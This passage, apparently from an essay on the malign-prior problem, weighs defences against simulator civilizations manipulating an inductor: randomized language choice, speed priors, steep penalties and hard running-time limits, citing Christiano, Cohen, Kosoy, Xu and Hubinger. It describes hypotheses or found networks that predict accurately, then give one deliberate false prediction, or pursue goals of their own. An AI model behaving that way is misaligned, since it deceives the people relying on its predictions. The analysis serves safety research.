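The builders might prefer to choose the language by tossing a quantum coin 30 times, since no simulation could predict the result. This works only if the inductor never sees the tosses. If they are in its record, the intended model needs 30 extra bits of text to specify them. The manipulators whom the chosen language favours don't need those bits, because they care only about inductors that use that language and write only records in which the tosses select it. They therefore gain 30 bits over the intended model, which is the whole advantage that the defence should have removed. Historical data in a deterministic universe avoid this problem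 because the intended model can compute them.

The choice of languages also matters. Suppose the builders' list includes contrived languages like Neth's, which add 30 bits to the description of the builders' own universe. In those cases, the intended model loses as much as the manipulators do. The builders should leave such languages out, but a shorter list makes the chosen language easier to guess. If only 1,000 languages remain, the manipulators lose 10 bits to this defence instead of 30.

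Civilizations could also coordinate against the defence, as Xu notes. Suppose a billion civilizations, each favoured by a different language, all serve the same target and write the same answer. Whichever language the builders pick, one of the civilizations has its full weight. But each member spends the full amount of resources and gets only a billionth of a decision on average. If the stakes equal its own resources and it has a 20% chance of changing the decision, it expects to gain $2 \times 10^{-10}$ of those resources. That is well above the $10^{-18}$ needed for computing but far below the $10^{-6}$ needed for channels, so coordination defeats the randomized prior only if the channels take very few resources.

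### Penalizing running time

The speed prior also reduces the manipulators' weight, but by penalizing running time. The penalty is at least 229 bits for a program containing the civilization in the worked example, 109 more than for a direct neuron-level simulation of the inductor's world. If the programs differed in no other way, the manipulators' weight would be about $1.5 \times 10^{-33}$. Even if they counted only their computing as a cost, the decision would have to control $3 \times 10^{15}$ times as much as they own for the gain to exceed the cost.

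The speed prior also removes the advantage of very large universes. A program that contains a civilization with $10^{140}$ operations loses at least 465 bits, 236 more than one that contains the civilization in the worked example. Xu also notes that the manipulators need time to take control of their universe, learn its physics and simulate others before they can write anything. A program in which they do all this in a thousandth of the running time loses about 10 fewer bits, so a civilization that develops very quickly might still dominate.

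However, the penalty also rules out the exact version of the intended model, so the manipulators have to match only an approximation. This lowers one of their costs and turns the third case into the first.

Christiano's more serious objection, which he and Cohen argued about at length, was that a fast approximation of the world may be very complicated because it contains all the shortcuts that make it fast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the laws of physics take 1,000 bits and a good fast approximation takes 100,000. A program that states the approximation must contain all 100,000 bits. A program whose inhabitants are given the laws needs little more than 1,000 bits, because the inhabitants can work out the shortcuts while it runs. Its 229-bit penalty for running time is small compared with the roughly 99,000 bits it saves.

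Cohen answered that the speed prior also contains programs that do this science without any inhabitants, by searching for good approximations, and that such programs have no goals that could lead to a deliberate deviation. He pointed out that the powerful algorithms humans have found useful tend to have short descriptions. Christiano replied that a brute-force search would take so long that it would have almost no weight under the speed prior, and asked for an example of a search that is shorter or faster than every program containing agents. Cohen suggested a powerful heuristic search but did not specify one.

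The time penalty does give Cohen's search an advantage, because the search doesn't have to wait for life to evolve. If the search took $10^{40}$ steps, it would lose about 133 bits, 96 fewer than the program of the civilization in the worked example. The civilization would win only if the search program were at least 96 bits longer than its own. Nobody knows how long a good search program would have to be, which also left their argument about beacons unsettled.

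A steeper speed penalty would exclude more. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* cites Christiano's example of neural networks without weight sharing, in which every step of the computation needs its own parameters. If each step added one bit, the worked civilization's program would lose $10^{69}$ bits instead of 229. Christiano thought the good arguments for a speed penalty were those based only on running time, not simplicity. He also thought the penalty has to be larger when the inductor's physics is harder to compute. A steeper penalty would make the inductor less accurate, since it would also fall on honest programs that repeat a simple rule many times.

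Another objection is that a program may not need to contain the civilization at all. The same post argues that a hypothesis can reason in the abstract about the probability that the Earth is a copy built by aliens, and that this reasoning can be both short and fast. A reader doubted this because the hypothesis would still have to simulate the aliens to learn which bits they write. The reader seems to be right if the hypothesis must predict an exact message. But if it only needs to know roughly what the aliens want, it could use general statistics about civilizations, as Kosoy's proposed science of metacosmology would.

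In her review of Xu's post, Kosoy says the attack can apply to speed priors and to neural networks. She thinks an inductor is vulnerable if it favours simple explanations, its hypotheses refer directly to its own observations, and it reasons well enough to work out what simulators would do. Matolcsi's version of the argument, in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case*, doesn't depend on the universal prior either. His Oracle could use a speed prior and still conclude that it was probably in a simulation. If Kosoy and Matolcsi are right, a speed prior's penalty on running time protects an inductor that runs every program, but does little to protect one that only reasons about which programs might exist.

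Xu summarizes an argument by Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, that even a fast program can contain a slow one. Suppose the fastest way to classify pictures is to search for a neural network and then use whatever the search finds. Looking for a fast network would make the search longer, so the quickest method overall may use a network that wastes time. That network could use the extra time to pursue goals of its own, including influence over the speed prior.

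Builders can also set a hard limit on running time. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) limits its fixed-length speed prior to $n^2$ steps, which keeps the calculation manageable but gives up any guarantee of converging to the full speed prior. If $n$ were 8 million, the length of Xu's record in bits, the limit would be $6.4 \times 10^{13}$ steps. For the limit to allow a program that contains the civilization in the worked example, $n$ would have to be about $3 \times 10^{34}$.

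Two readers of Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* disagreed about whether such a limit makes an inductor safe. One argued that the limited version keeps the main guarantee of the original, because its total loss never exceeds the length of any efficient predictor that fits within the limits. The other pointed out that the limit would usually exclude the actual universe as a hypothesis, since simulating it takes so much computation. The inductor would then work only because a brute-force search had found a better prediction method, and that method might have goals. It could predict accurately for as long as necessary and then make one false prediction when it mattered.

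The guarantee on total loss doesn't prevent this manipulation, for the same reason it doesn't protect the universal prior. But the manipulator would have no planets or accelerators. It could run for no more steps than the limit allows, and any steps it used for planning couldn't be used to predict the next bit.
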